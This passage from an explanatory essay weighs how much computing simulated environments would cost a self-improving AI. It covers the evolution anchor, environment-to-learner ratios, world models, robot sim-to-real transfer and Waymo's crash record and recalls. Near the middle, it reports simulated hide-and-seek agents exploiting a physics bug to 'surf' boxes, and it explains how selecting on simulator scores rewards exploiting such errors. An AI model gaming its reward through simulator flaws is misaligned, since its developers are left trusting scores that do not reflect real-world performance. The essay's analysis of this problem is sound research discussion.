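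These figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the fourth premise. Simulating a very small bacterium atom by atom would take 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so coarse-graining reduces the computing needed for a cell by a factor of roughly a trillion. The climate and the cell each need only about one to ten times as much computing as one brain-equivalent, at the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. A million brain-equivalents would use far more computing than the simulated mouse cortex. Of the earlier examples, only the fully detailed airliner would need more than a million brain-equivalents.

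A simulation can't test anything that depends on what it leaves out. The simulated mouse cortex might help researchers study how a seizure spreads, but it can't learn, so it can't be used to test a new way of teaching. The cell model depends on reaction rates that somebody had to measure, and it covers only one unusually simple bacterium. A human cell has about 40 times as many genes and a far more complicated structure. The climate model can show how rain patterns change as the air warms, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit.

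### Simulators learned from data

Neural networks can make some of these predictions with much less computing, because they learn the relation between a starting point and a result and skip most of the steps in between. But they have to be trained on examples of the right answer, which must come from experiments or slower simulators.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold usually takes minutes. Simulating a protein of typical size in water for a thousandth of a second, by the method used for atoms in the previous section, would take 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP, perhaps thousands of times as much as the prediction. AlphaFold can skip simulating the folding because it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades. It predicts the protein's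 final shape but gives little information about how the protein folds or moves.

Later versions also predict how a protein holds other molecules, including drugs. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested several of these models in 2025 by changing the protein so that the molecule should no longer fit or stick. The models often put it in the same place anyway. They seem to have memorized where such molecules usually go rather than learned the forces that hold them there. This is a problem for anyone designing a protein unlike those in nature.

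Weather forecasting has better data. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, learned from 39 years of global weather records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, instead of about an hour on a supercomputer. In DeepMind's 2023 tests, it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures. The records are partly simulated too, since meteorologists use a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations.

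Extreme weather is harder to simulate because the records contain few examples. In 2025, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a similar model on data with all the strong tropical cyclones removed, and its forecasts of the strongest ones were consistently too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, using what it had learned from other oceans. So a learned simulator can apply a known kind of event to a new place but may fail when the event itself is new, and a self-improving AI would need it to do both.

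Learned models of the forces between atoms are trained on calculated data. To build the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, Meta and its partners ran more than 100 million calculations with density functional theory, the approximate quantum method that chemists use most. This took about 6 billion processor-hours. At 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per processor core, that is roughly 10^24 FLOP, a few hundred times less than Grok 4's training. Models trained on such data can be about 10,000 times faster than density functional theory. This is probably the best case for simulation that needs little compute, because computers can produce as much training data as anyone will pay for, without a laboratory.

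The models reproduce the errors of density functional theory and add some of their own. Bowen Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that three widely used models underestimated forces in crystals with defects, at surfaces and in other disturbed arrangements, because most of their training examples showed atoms near their resting positions. A small amount of extra data largely corrected this. The correction was easy because the forces could be calculated with the slower density functional theory, subject to that theory's own errors.

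No such theory exists for cells. Several groups have trained "virtual cell" models on measurements from millions of cells, in the hope of predicting how a drug or a genetic change will affect a cell. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. The first test used experiments in which biologists had activated genes singly and in pairs. Adding up the effects of the two single genes predicted the effect of a pair more accurately than any of the seven models did. The second test used experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of single genes. For genes whose effects were not in the training data, no model consistently beat a simple linear formula or the average of the earlier results.

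The models' poor results may be partly due to how they were scored. Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that common accuracy measures can give a good score to a model that always predicts the average, and that some deep-learning models do beat such simple rules on better-designed measures. This makes the models look more promising, but they would have to do much better than an average to replace an experiment.

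## How does the cost of an environment compare with the cost of the learner in it?

A simulator that seems to need a lot of computing on its own may be a small part of the total when the AI learning inside it needs much more. The sceptic's fourth premise therefore depends on the ratio of the environment cost, the computing spent on the simulated surroundings, to the learner cost, the computing spent on the AI that acts in them. The longest argument about this ratio concerns evolution, which produced human intelligence with a whole planet as its environment.

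### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It bases the forecast on six quantities from biology. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. If engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, that much computing should be enough to produce human-level intelligence again.

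The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny, so Cotra took the nematode, a very small worm, as the average ancestor. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumed that each one's nervous system does the equivalent of 10^4 FLOP/s. That makes 10^25 FLOP/s for all of them, and

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

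Humans don't change the total much. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the total for the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

The result is 200 trillion times the computing used to train Grok 4, and would take Colossus 2 about a trillion years. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight in her forecast, but others have used it as an upper limit on the computing human-level AI could require.

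*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) made an earlier estimate by counting insects. It assumed 10^25 neurons in the world at any time and a billion years of evolution, simulated in one year of computing. This takes 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is, or roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. (The paper gives the lower speed as 10^31 FLOP/s, but its factors multiply to 10^34.) Cotra's figure is just below the bottom of this range.

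### The world the neurons lived in

Both estimates count only nerve cells. Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that what a neuron does depends on what the animal sees, touches and eats, so anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. One of Sempere's readers pointed out that feeding each neuron the right signals would take far less computing than simulating the world, but nobody knows the right signals without first working out what was happening around the animal.

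Sempere did not know how big a world evolution needs. He suggested that it might be as simple as the video game Minecraft, which runs on a home computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Or it might be an entire Earth simulated as finely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere, which he thought might take far more computing power than existing supercomputers have. For the atmosphere alone, he gave the example of a planned weather computer of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

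The weather computer would add less than a hundred-millionth to the 10^25 FLOP/s for the neurons, and Minecraft would add far less than that. So the objection matters only if evolution needs a world much more detailed than any weather forecast. It might, because a weather model divides the air into blocks kilometres wide, while a worm a millimetre long has to find bacteria in the soil.

If the environment received as much computing as the neurons, each of the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot of ten metres by ten would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a modest gaming graphics card provides. That is probably enough for a convincing landscape with trees, rivers and large animals. But there are about two million worms per square metre, and each would have only 10,000 FLOP/s for everything it touches. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s for its surroundings would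 raise the environment's computing to 10^32 FLOP/s, ten million times the learner's, and the total to 10^48 FLOP.

Whether Sempere is right therefore depends on whether the worms need realistic surroundings. An engineer who cares only about the last few million years, when brains became large, could leave out most of the worms. Someone who thinks the basic design of nervous systems was the hard part would need to keep many of them, because much of that design evolved in very small animals living in mud.

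### From a video game to every atom

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) collected the criticisms of Cotra's figure and converted them to FLOP where possible. The estimates of how much compute the environment would require differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

| What the estimate covers | FLOP over evolutionary history | Multiple of Cotra's 10^41 |
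|---|---|---|
| A Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| The atmosphere, on an older weather supercomputer | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| The Earth's whole energy budget, converted to computing | 10^45 | 10^4 |
| Living things and surroundings, at one operation per atom per second | 10^60 | 10^19 |

The first two rows assume that the computer runs at top speed for 10^16 seconds. This overestimates the computing needed for the weather model, which simulated a day in about 25 minutes. By Ahuja and Schmidt's numbers, a simulated day took about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than 5 × 10^11 FLOP for each simulated second. A fairly old model of the global atmosphere therefore needs about as much computing as Minecraft.

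The third row comes from Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. The planet receives about 4 × 10^24 joules per year, enough to erase 10^47 bits a year at the Landauer limit and a temperature near that of empty space. Erdil then reduced the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, because the Earth is warmer, each FLOP takes many erasures, living things are far less efficient than the limit allows, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. That left 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

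Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of either the human brain or the whole human body, which also powers muscles and organs. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight yielded less computing than a joule used by a person. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain and about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

These bounds are less secure than they look because they depend on very large deductions for energy that did no computing. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP, whereas the bounds are around 10^40.

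They also do not answer Sempere's objection, as Ahuja and Schmidt accept. A falling raindrop uses very little energy, but a computer may use much more to work out where it will land. The Earth's energy budget therefore puts no upper limit on the energy needed to simulate it.

### Does the atom-by-atom figure hold up?

The figure of 10^60 comes from the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which argues that neurons have no special place in evolution. It makes sense to count the brain's computing when a baby learns, because learning changes the brain. But evolution changes DNA, and whether a stretch of DNA survives depends as much on the heart, the gut and the weather as on the brain. The post concludes that a true upper limit has to include every molecule.

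The post allows 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, this gives

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60

(The post itself prints 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but its factors give 10^44 and 10^60.)

A figure of 10^44 atoms is large enough to cover life on Earth but not its surroundings. All living things together contain roughly 10^41 atoms, a thousandth of that figure. But the atmosphere alone contains about 10^44 atoms, and the oceans contain about a thousand times as many as the atmosphere.

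One operation per atom per second is much too low, as the post admits. The earlier atomic estimates for cells and brains used 10^17 to 10^18, which raises the total for the same 10^44 atoms to between 10^77 and 10^78 FLOP. Including the oceans would raise it to at least 10^80. So 10^60 is at least 17 orders of magnitude too low for an atomic simulation, and far too high for any coarser simulation that a sensible engineer would attempt.

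### Would anyone need to copy evolution's environment?

Shulman and Bostrom noticed the problem ten years before Sempere. They wrote that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", and they deliberately left the environment out of their figures. They doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would resemble nature. Theorem-proving programs, for example, learn in environments made only of symbols, and an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly instead of fast reflexes or good eyesight.

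Natural selection was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, as in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and in very dangerous places selection barely favored learning, because animals died before they could benefit from it. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but said they had no good basis for choosing among these figures.

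They also considered giving the simulated creatures robot bodies, so that the real world could serve as the environment. This would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but evolution would have to run in real time, and its important steps might take millions of years. This option is an extreme case of the sceptic's third premise.

Cotra's report discusses the environment, though its formula for training compute has no term for it. Cotra argues that the environment needs almost no computing for an AI that works with text, code, images or video. She is less sure about an AI that has to learn in a rich simulated world, but still expects the learner to use most of the computing. Her evidence is that video game-playing programs use about as much computing as the games do and still play imperfectly, so a larger learner could keep improving in the same game. The populations in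 evolution were also larger than necessary, because food supplies determined their size and survival was a very noisy test of an animal's brain.

She did not claim that this settled the matter. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that data and environments could be bottlenecks even if the computing becomes affordable.

The replies make it plausible that an environment could take little compute, but they weaken the evidence from evolution, which is useful because evolution worked in the environment it had. Someone who substitutes a much simpler environment is guessing that evolution would have worked there too. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to estimate the compute needed for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence. They could not decide how small the planet could be, which organisms to leave out, or which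 hundreds of millions of years to skip. They gave up after about 20 hours, partly because any answer would have been speculation about what evolution might have needed.

The comparison also changes over time. Cotra's forecast, as *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises it, assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. Better ways of training neural networks don't reduce the computation needed to simulate water or soil. If the learner's computation fell a thousandfold and the environment's stayed the same, an environment that began at 1% of the learner's computation would end up needing ten times as much as the learner.

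### What built systems spend

The ratio between the computing used by the environment and by the learner varies enormously among the systems engineers have built. In the table below, the ratios for OpenAI's two systems are based on the top speeds of the hardware, assuming 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per CPU core. The ratios for the other two systems are based on rough counts of operations.

| System | Environment cost | Learner cost | Environment's share |
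|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero playing chess | a few thousand operations per position | 3 × 10^9 FLOP per position | about 0.0001% |
| Language model repairing software | 6 × 10^13 FLOP per attempt | 2 × 10^16 FLOP per attempt | 0.3% |
| OpenAI Five playing Dota 2 | 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | about 70% |
| OpenAI's robot hand | 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | about 70% |

AlphaZero is the extreme case of a learner that takes far more computing than its environment. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the practice games, and almost all of their computation went into running the neural network. A computer can update a chessboard and list the legal moves with a few thousand simple operations, about a millionth of what the network uses to evaluate the position.

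OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players, learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in 2019. Dota 2 has more than a hundred characters, hundreds of items and a large map, and its makers designed it for human players rather than for training AI. OpenAI's 2018 description of the system lists 128,000 processor cores to run the games and 256 graphics chips to train the network. The core count somewhat overstates the computing that the environment needed, because the cores also ran the network that chose the players' moves.

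Robots give a similar ratio. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block between its fingers, using 6,144 processor cores to simulate the hands and eight graphics chips for the learning. In 2021, Nvidia's Isaac Gym moved the physics onto the same graphics chip as the learner. The chip can simulate thousands of robots at once and no longer has to wait for data from other processors. Nvidia reported that this made training 100 to 1,000 times faster. Nikita Rudin and colleagues used the system that year to teach a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, with 4,096 simulated copies practising at once on one chip. An environment may therefore be expensive only because nobody has yet written it for the right hardware.

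For agents that write software, the environment is usually a sealed-off copy of an operating system containing a project's code and tests. If a language model with 100 billion parameters reads and writes 100,000 tokens while fixing a bug, and the tests then run for five minutes on four processor cores, the model uses about 300 times as much computing as the tests. The tests can still cause problems because they take up memory and may leave expensive AI chips idle while they run.

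This changes when the program under test needs a lot of computing. If the agent tests a way to train neural networks, and the trial uses one H100 for eight hours at a third of the chip's top speed, the trial takes about 1,000 times as much computing as the agent.

A given environment takes a smaller share of the total computation as the learner grows. For a brain-equivalent learner running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Minecraft on a home computer would use only 0.05% of the total. This supports Cotra's expectation as long as the environment stays the same. But a more capable learner may learn all it can from a simple environment and then need a richer one.

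Simulating the other people in a rich environment may take more computation than any other part of it. A simulated shop with 1,000 customers, each as complex as a real person, would need 1,000 times as much computation for the customers as for a shopkeeper of human ability. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponents are copies of the learner and their experience also counts as training. In an online debate about testing AI inside game-like worlds, one participant estimated that a simulated 30-year upbringing would take only about 10^25 FLOP and thought that simulating the world would add little to it. A critic replied that an AI kept away from the internet would have nothing to learn from unless someone also simulated a society to write the books. Developers could supply old books instead, but a shopkeeper would still need customers who respond.

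### Worlds made by neural networks

The newest environments are large world models trained on recorded video. The model receives the most recent video and the player's latest action, such as a step to the left, and generates the next frame. It then adds that frame to its input and generates another.

DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world a user can walk around in, at 24 frames per second. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, and the network retains what it has shown for up to about a minute. DeepMind also placed one of its game-playing agents in these worlds and gave it goals to reach. In January 2026, Google opened a version called Project Genie to some subscribers, limiting each visit to 60 seconds. TechCrunch reported at the launch that each session needs a dedicated chip. In February, the driverless-car company Waymo announced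 a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates what a car's cameras and laser scanners would record, including events too rare or dangerous to stage on a real road.

DeepMind has not published Genie 3's size, so the ratio of its computing cost to the learner's is unknown. Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, allows a better estimate. Its network has about two billion parameters and learned to simulate Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. The AI player then practised entirely inside the simulation. When tested in the real game, it found diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

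One H100 chip can run the Dreamer 4 world in real time. The chip's top speed is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 4,000 times that of the home computer that runs the original game and about twice one brain-equivalent. The player adds only a few small layers to the network that generates the world, so almost all the computing goes into the environment. This division is partly artificial, because the player also uses that network to interpret what it sees.

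A learned world is therefore a poor choice where a programmer has already written a good simulator. It makes more sense for settings like a busy street or a messy kitchen, for which no one has written the rules but plenty of video exists. Training the network takes a lot of computing, but developers do it only once, however many learners practise inside. The computing needed to run the network grows with the number of learners that act independently, because each needs its own stream of frames.

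### One world or many?

All of these ratios depend on how many learners share a world. If there are N learners that each need L FLOP/s, and W worlds that each need E FLOP/s, the environment's share of the computing is

W × E / (W × E + N × L)

Suppose there are 10,000 learners, each using 10^15 FLOP/s, and simulating one world takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundred times as much as one learner. The learners need 10^19 FLOP/s in total, and each world adds another 10^17 FLOP/s.

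| Learners per world | Number of worlds | Environment's share | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 1.01 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 2 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 91% | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99% | 1.01 × 10^21 |

With the same learners and the same simulator, the environment can take a trivial share of the computing or nearly all of it, depending on whether the learners share one world. Giving each learner a separate world makes the total a hundred times larger. At top speed, Colossus 2 could run the shared version with 0.3% of its capacity and the separate version with about a third.

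Animals all evolved on one planet, so a simulation of evolution would need only one environment, shared by all of them. Even a very detailed Earth might therefore add little to Cotra's figure. Sharing an environment also suits learners that are meant to compete or cooperate, because each has to learn about the others.

An AI comparing redesigns of itself usually has to test each one in a separate world. If two versions of a trading program operate in the same market, one may profit only because the other makes mistakes, so the result does not show how either would do alone. Some jobs also have room for only one version. Two versions cannot both run the same power grid, and a patient who has received one treatment is no longer in the same condition for the next.

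Sharing a world also makes test results less independent. The earlier calculation that 10,000 tests of each version can reveal a two-point gain assumed that the tests were independent. If 10,000 traders all go through the same market crash, their results are good evidence of how they handle that crash but weak evidence of how they would handle another. Some of the tests therefore need to run in separate worlds with different crashes.

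The computer can give each version of the learner a separate world without simulating all of it from scratch. If the versions differ only in what they do after a certain moment, the computer can simulate everything up to that moment once, save the result and start each test from a copy. It can also reuse whatever the learner does not affect. For example, the walking robots in Isaac Gym practised on the same ground, which the computer stored once, and passed through one another instead of colliding.

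In the example with 10,000 learners, suppose that 99% of each world's computing goes into things that no learner influences, such as the weather and distant cities. The computer can simulate these once, using about 10^17 FLOP/s, and replay them for every learner. The remaining 1% takes 10^15 FLOP/s per learner, or 10^19 in total, so the environment's share of all computing falls from 99% to about half. Replaying the same weather also makes it fairer to compare versions of the AI, because none gets easier weather than another.

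The saving is smaller when a plan has wide effects. An AI that tests a delivery route can treat almost all of its city as fixed, but a new currency would change prices, wages and people's decisions, so the computer would have to recalculate them for every version of the currency the AI tests.

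## Do skills and designs tested in simulation work in reality?

Skills and designs usually do worse in reality than in simulation, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. It has two main causes. The simulator may get the physics wrong, for example by giving a floor too much grip, so that a robot that walked well in simulation slips on the real floor. Even if the physics is right, the simulator may leave out a situation. For example, a robot that practised in a simulated kitchen without a dog has never had to step over one.

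Engineers can correct errors in a simulation's physics by comparing the simulated floor with a real one. Situations the simulation leaves out are harder to fix, because somebody first has to notice the gap.

### OpenAI's robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known attempt to close the gap between simulation and reality. A team at OpenAI trained an AI entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Their method, domain randomisation, trains the AI in many slightly wrong simulators rather than one perfect one, in the hope that reality will fall within their range.

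The researchers began with an approximate simulator. They sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, saw that the joints moved differently, and added simulated tendons and pulleys to make the movements more alike. They matched the cube only roughly. Training started in this single version of the world, and a program added more varied versions as the AI improved. The program set one property, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and tested the AI there. It widened the range by a small step if the AI did well and narrowed it if the AI did badly. By the end, the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from about 0.6 to 1.4 times its normal strength.

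An AI that has to handle so many versions of the simulation does better if it can work out which one it is in. The network had a memory, and in simulated tests its time to flip the cube fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 seconds over the first few flips. It slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory or changed the physics halfway through.

The effect of the variation is clearest in the separate network that located the cube in camera images. When the researchers trained it on images without variation, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation and by 129° on real images, which is no better than guessing. When they trained it with variation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

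The hand's training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then tested the real hand ten times on a sequence of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. The best version of the AI got at least halfway in six attempts and finished in two. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The cube in those attempts had built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the AI relied on cameras instead, it got halfway twice and never finished. The AI learned only to handle the cube, because an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn.

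A skill learned in simulation can also work well in reality at first and less well later. An earlier AI from the same project turned a block correctly about 19 times in a row on average. After the researchers updated the hand and its surroundings, the same AI averaged four.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

The most impressive recent example is Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony. It learned to control its arm by trial and error in simulated rallies, which Sony AI started from recorded real situations. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace beat elite players in April 2025 but could not beat professionals. Between February and April 2026, it beat seven ranked professionals under official rules. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* adds that Ace reacted well to balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate.

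Table tennis suits this approach, since the table never changes and the physics of a flying ball is well understood. Ace also has nine cameras around the court, which let it see more than its opponents do (Fortune, *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, 2026). Most robots have to cope with objects and rooms that vary much more.

Results for handling objects are mixed. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to help choose the variations for training, and reports an average real success rate of 78% over six tasks with no real demonstrations. In stacking, its robot succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 86% in reality, while a robot trained with ordinary domain randomisation fell from 89% to 58%. *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) tested one grasping AI on three robot hands, and it succeeded in 88%, 86% and 72% of 50 attempts with each.

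At the low end, *AffordSim* (2026) tested five AI models on a real robot arm after training them only in its simulator. The best succeeded in 25% of attempts and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten tries. A different kind of model, in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), averaged 35% success. The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking, but good transfer is clearly possible and not yet routine.

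Training on more simulated demonstrations can compensate for some of the simulation's inaccuracy. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot that had to walk and handle objects succeeded 43% of the time after training on 100 simulated demonstrations, 47% after 100 real ones, and 67% after 800 simulated ones. But real data still helps. *DEXTERA* (2026) trained three models only on simulated demonstrations, and their average success rates on real robots were between 16% and 37%. Adding a limited number of real demonstrations raised these to between 56% and 68%.

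### When the simulator picks the wrong version

An AI that uses a simulator to choose between versions of itself can tolerate a large gap between simulated and real performance, as long as the simulator ranks the versions correctly. If every version scored ten points lower in reality, the best one in simulation would still be the best. But some versions lose much more than others, which can change the ranking.

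*SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, a tool that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. The full system grasped the tool in 94% of simulated attempts and 90% of 50 real ones, but it kept the tissue properly held back in only 78% of the real attempts. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Part removed | Loss in simulation (percentage points) | Loss on the real robot (percentage points) |
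|---|---|---|
| Stopping short of the tool before the final approach | 10 | 22 |
| Smoothing of the movements | 8 | 36 |
| A mask that marks the tool in the camera image | 6 | 68 |

The simulator ranks the three parts in exactly the wrong order of importance. The simulated losses are so similar that chance could explain some of this, but it cannot explain the difference between 6 points and 68. An AI that used this simulator to choose which part to remove would have removed the mask, the part it needed most.

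Akkaya and colleagues also found that a higher score in simulation did not mean a higher score in reality when they taught the robot hand to turn a block. An AI trained with manually chosen variations averaged 42.5 successful turns in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. One trained with automatic variations averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

Training can make this worse because it rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator. In 2019, Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps so that the seekers could not use them to climb in. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and move it while standing on top, because the simulator let agents push themselves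 along even when their feet were off the floor. They rode the box to the shelter and looked over the wall. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could reach it, so both teams had become better at a version of the game that is impossible outside the simulator.

The researchers noticed the error because they could watch the simulation, and surfing on a box looks absurd. A similar error in a simulated chemical plant might be much harder to spot.

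Even without deliberate exploitation, choosing the highest score favours versions that the simulator overrates. Suppose N redesigns are all equally good, and the simulator's score for each contains an independent random error of typical size σ, following a bell curve. The winner's score will on average be too high by at most

σ√(2 ln N)

If σ is two points, the winner of 1,000 redesigns will look about 6.5 points better than it is, and the winner of a million almost 10 points better. Because this overestimate grows slowly with the number of redesigns, a simulator with small random errors can still find large improvements. Systematic errors, such as the one behind the surfing trick, are more dangerous because more training makes an AI better at exploiting them. Domain randomisation helps only if some versions of the simulator lack the error, so that a trick that depends on it fails in those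 versions.

### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Driving is the longest-running large test of learning in simulation. Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. According to Understanding AI, the company used the real miles as "ground truth" to check and improve the simulator.

In early 2024, Lee judged that this practice had not made the software superhuman. He accepted that it crashed much less often than the average person. But it sometimes handled unusual traffic patterns badly, it had trouble following directions from police officers, and Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides on freeways. He thought these weaknesses were to be expected, because a realistic simulation of a police officer would have to include the officer's brain.

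Waymo's crash record is now much longer and still very good. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, 270 million miles would result in about 180 such crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for human drivers.

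These are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer that caused injuries. The study included only 64 Waymo crashes, and the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

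Lee's judgement is out of date if "superhuman" means safer than the average driver on the roads where Waymo operates. That is a lower standard than in chess, where the program beats everyone, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In 2022, Waymo's researchers used reconstructions of real fatal crashes to compare the software with a model of a driver who is always alert. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model driver 62.5%, but this test was also a simulation.

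The real comparison is also limited mostly to surface streets in a few cities, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) cites experts who think this makes the safety record hard to judge. The data also show little about deaths, because at the average American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

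It is also impossible to say how much of the improvement came from simulation, because Waymo's real driving grew enormously over the same years.

### Floods, school buses and roadworks

Waymo's remaining failures mostly involve unusual situations, as Lee would have expected. In 2025, federal regulators began investigating why its cars sometimes slowed down for a stopped school bus and then drove past it. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than people do. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month. Whatever tests Waymo relied on had missed some failures. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin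 in January 2026.

Waymo's new world model is meant to simulate such situations before the cars meet them. Waymo (2026) argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data learns from limited experience, whereas one built on Genie 3 can draw on a huge variety of other video. One example, published in February 2026, showed a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Texas. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car might detect the water and slow down, but not stop. Waymo had thought of floods and could generate them in simulation, yet its software still handled one kind of flooded road badly. Besides generating a situation, developers have to test the right variations of it and know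 what the car should do in each. A model trained on video may also show convincing water but get wrong how deep it is or when a car loses its grip.

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the fault. This is a disadvantage of copying one AI many times, since every copy has the same faults. A correction can also reach every copy, but only after someone finds the fault.

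Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which removed one of Lee's objections. But in the summer of 2026, it recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the zone.

### Would a simulated rocket fail in the right ways?

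In Understanding AI, Lee also applies his point about which details a simulator can safely omit to an AI that designs rockets by launching them in simulation. He argues that if engineers have never thought of a particular failure, they probably won't account for it in either the design or the simulator. He adds that if they understand a failure well enough to simulate it, they could probably have avoided it in a real prototype.

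One of the failures he mentioned, fuel sloshing in a tank, ended an early SpaceX flight in March 2007. The second stage of a Falcon 1 rocket began to swing from side to side as its propellant sloshed, and it never reached orbit. SpaceX had simulated the sloshing beforehand and expected the control system to damp it. But according to the company's own review, the simulations left out two events that together made the sloshing dangerous. The stages bumped as they separated, and the second stage then turned sharply to get back on course.

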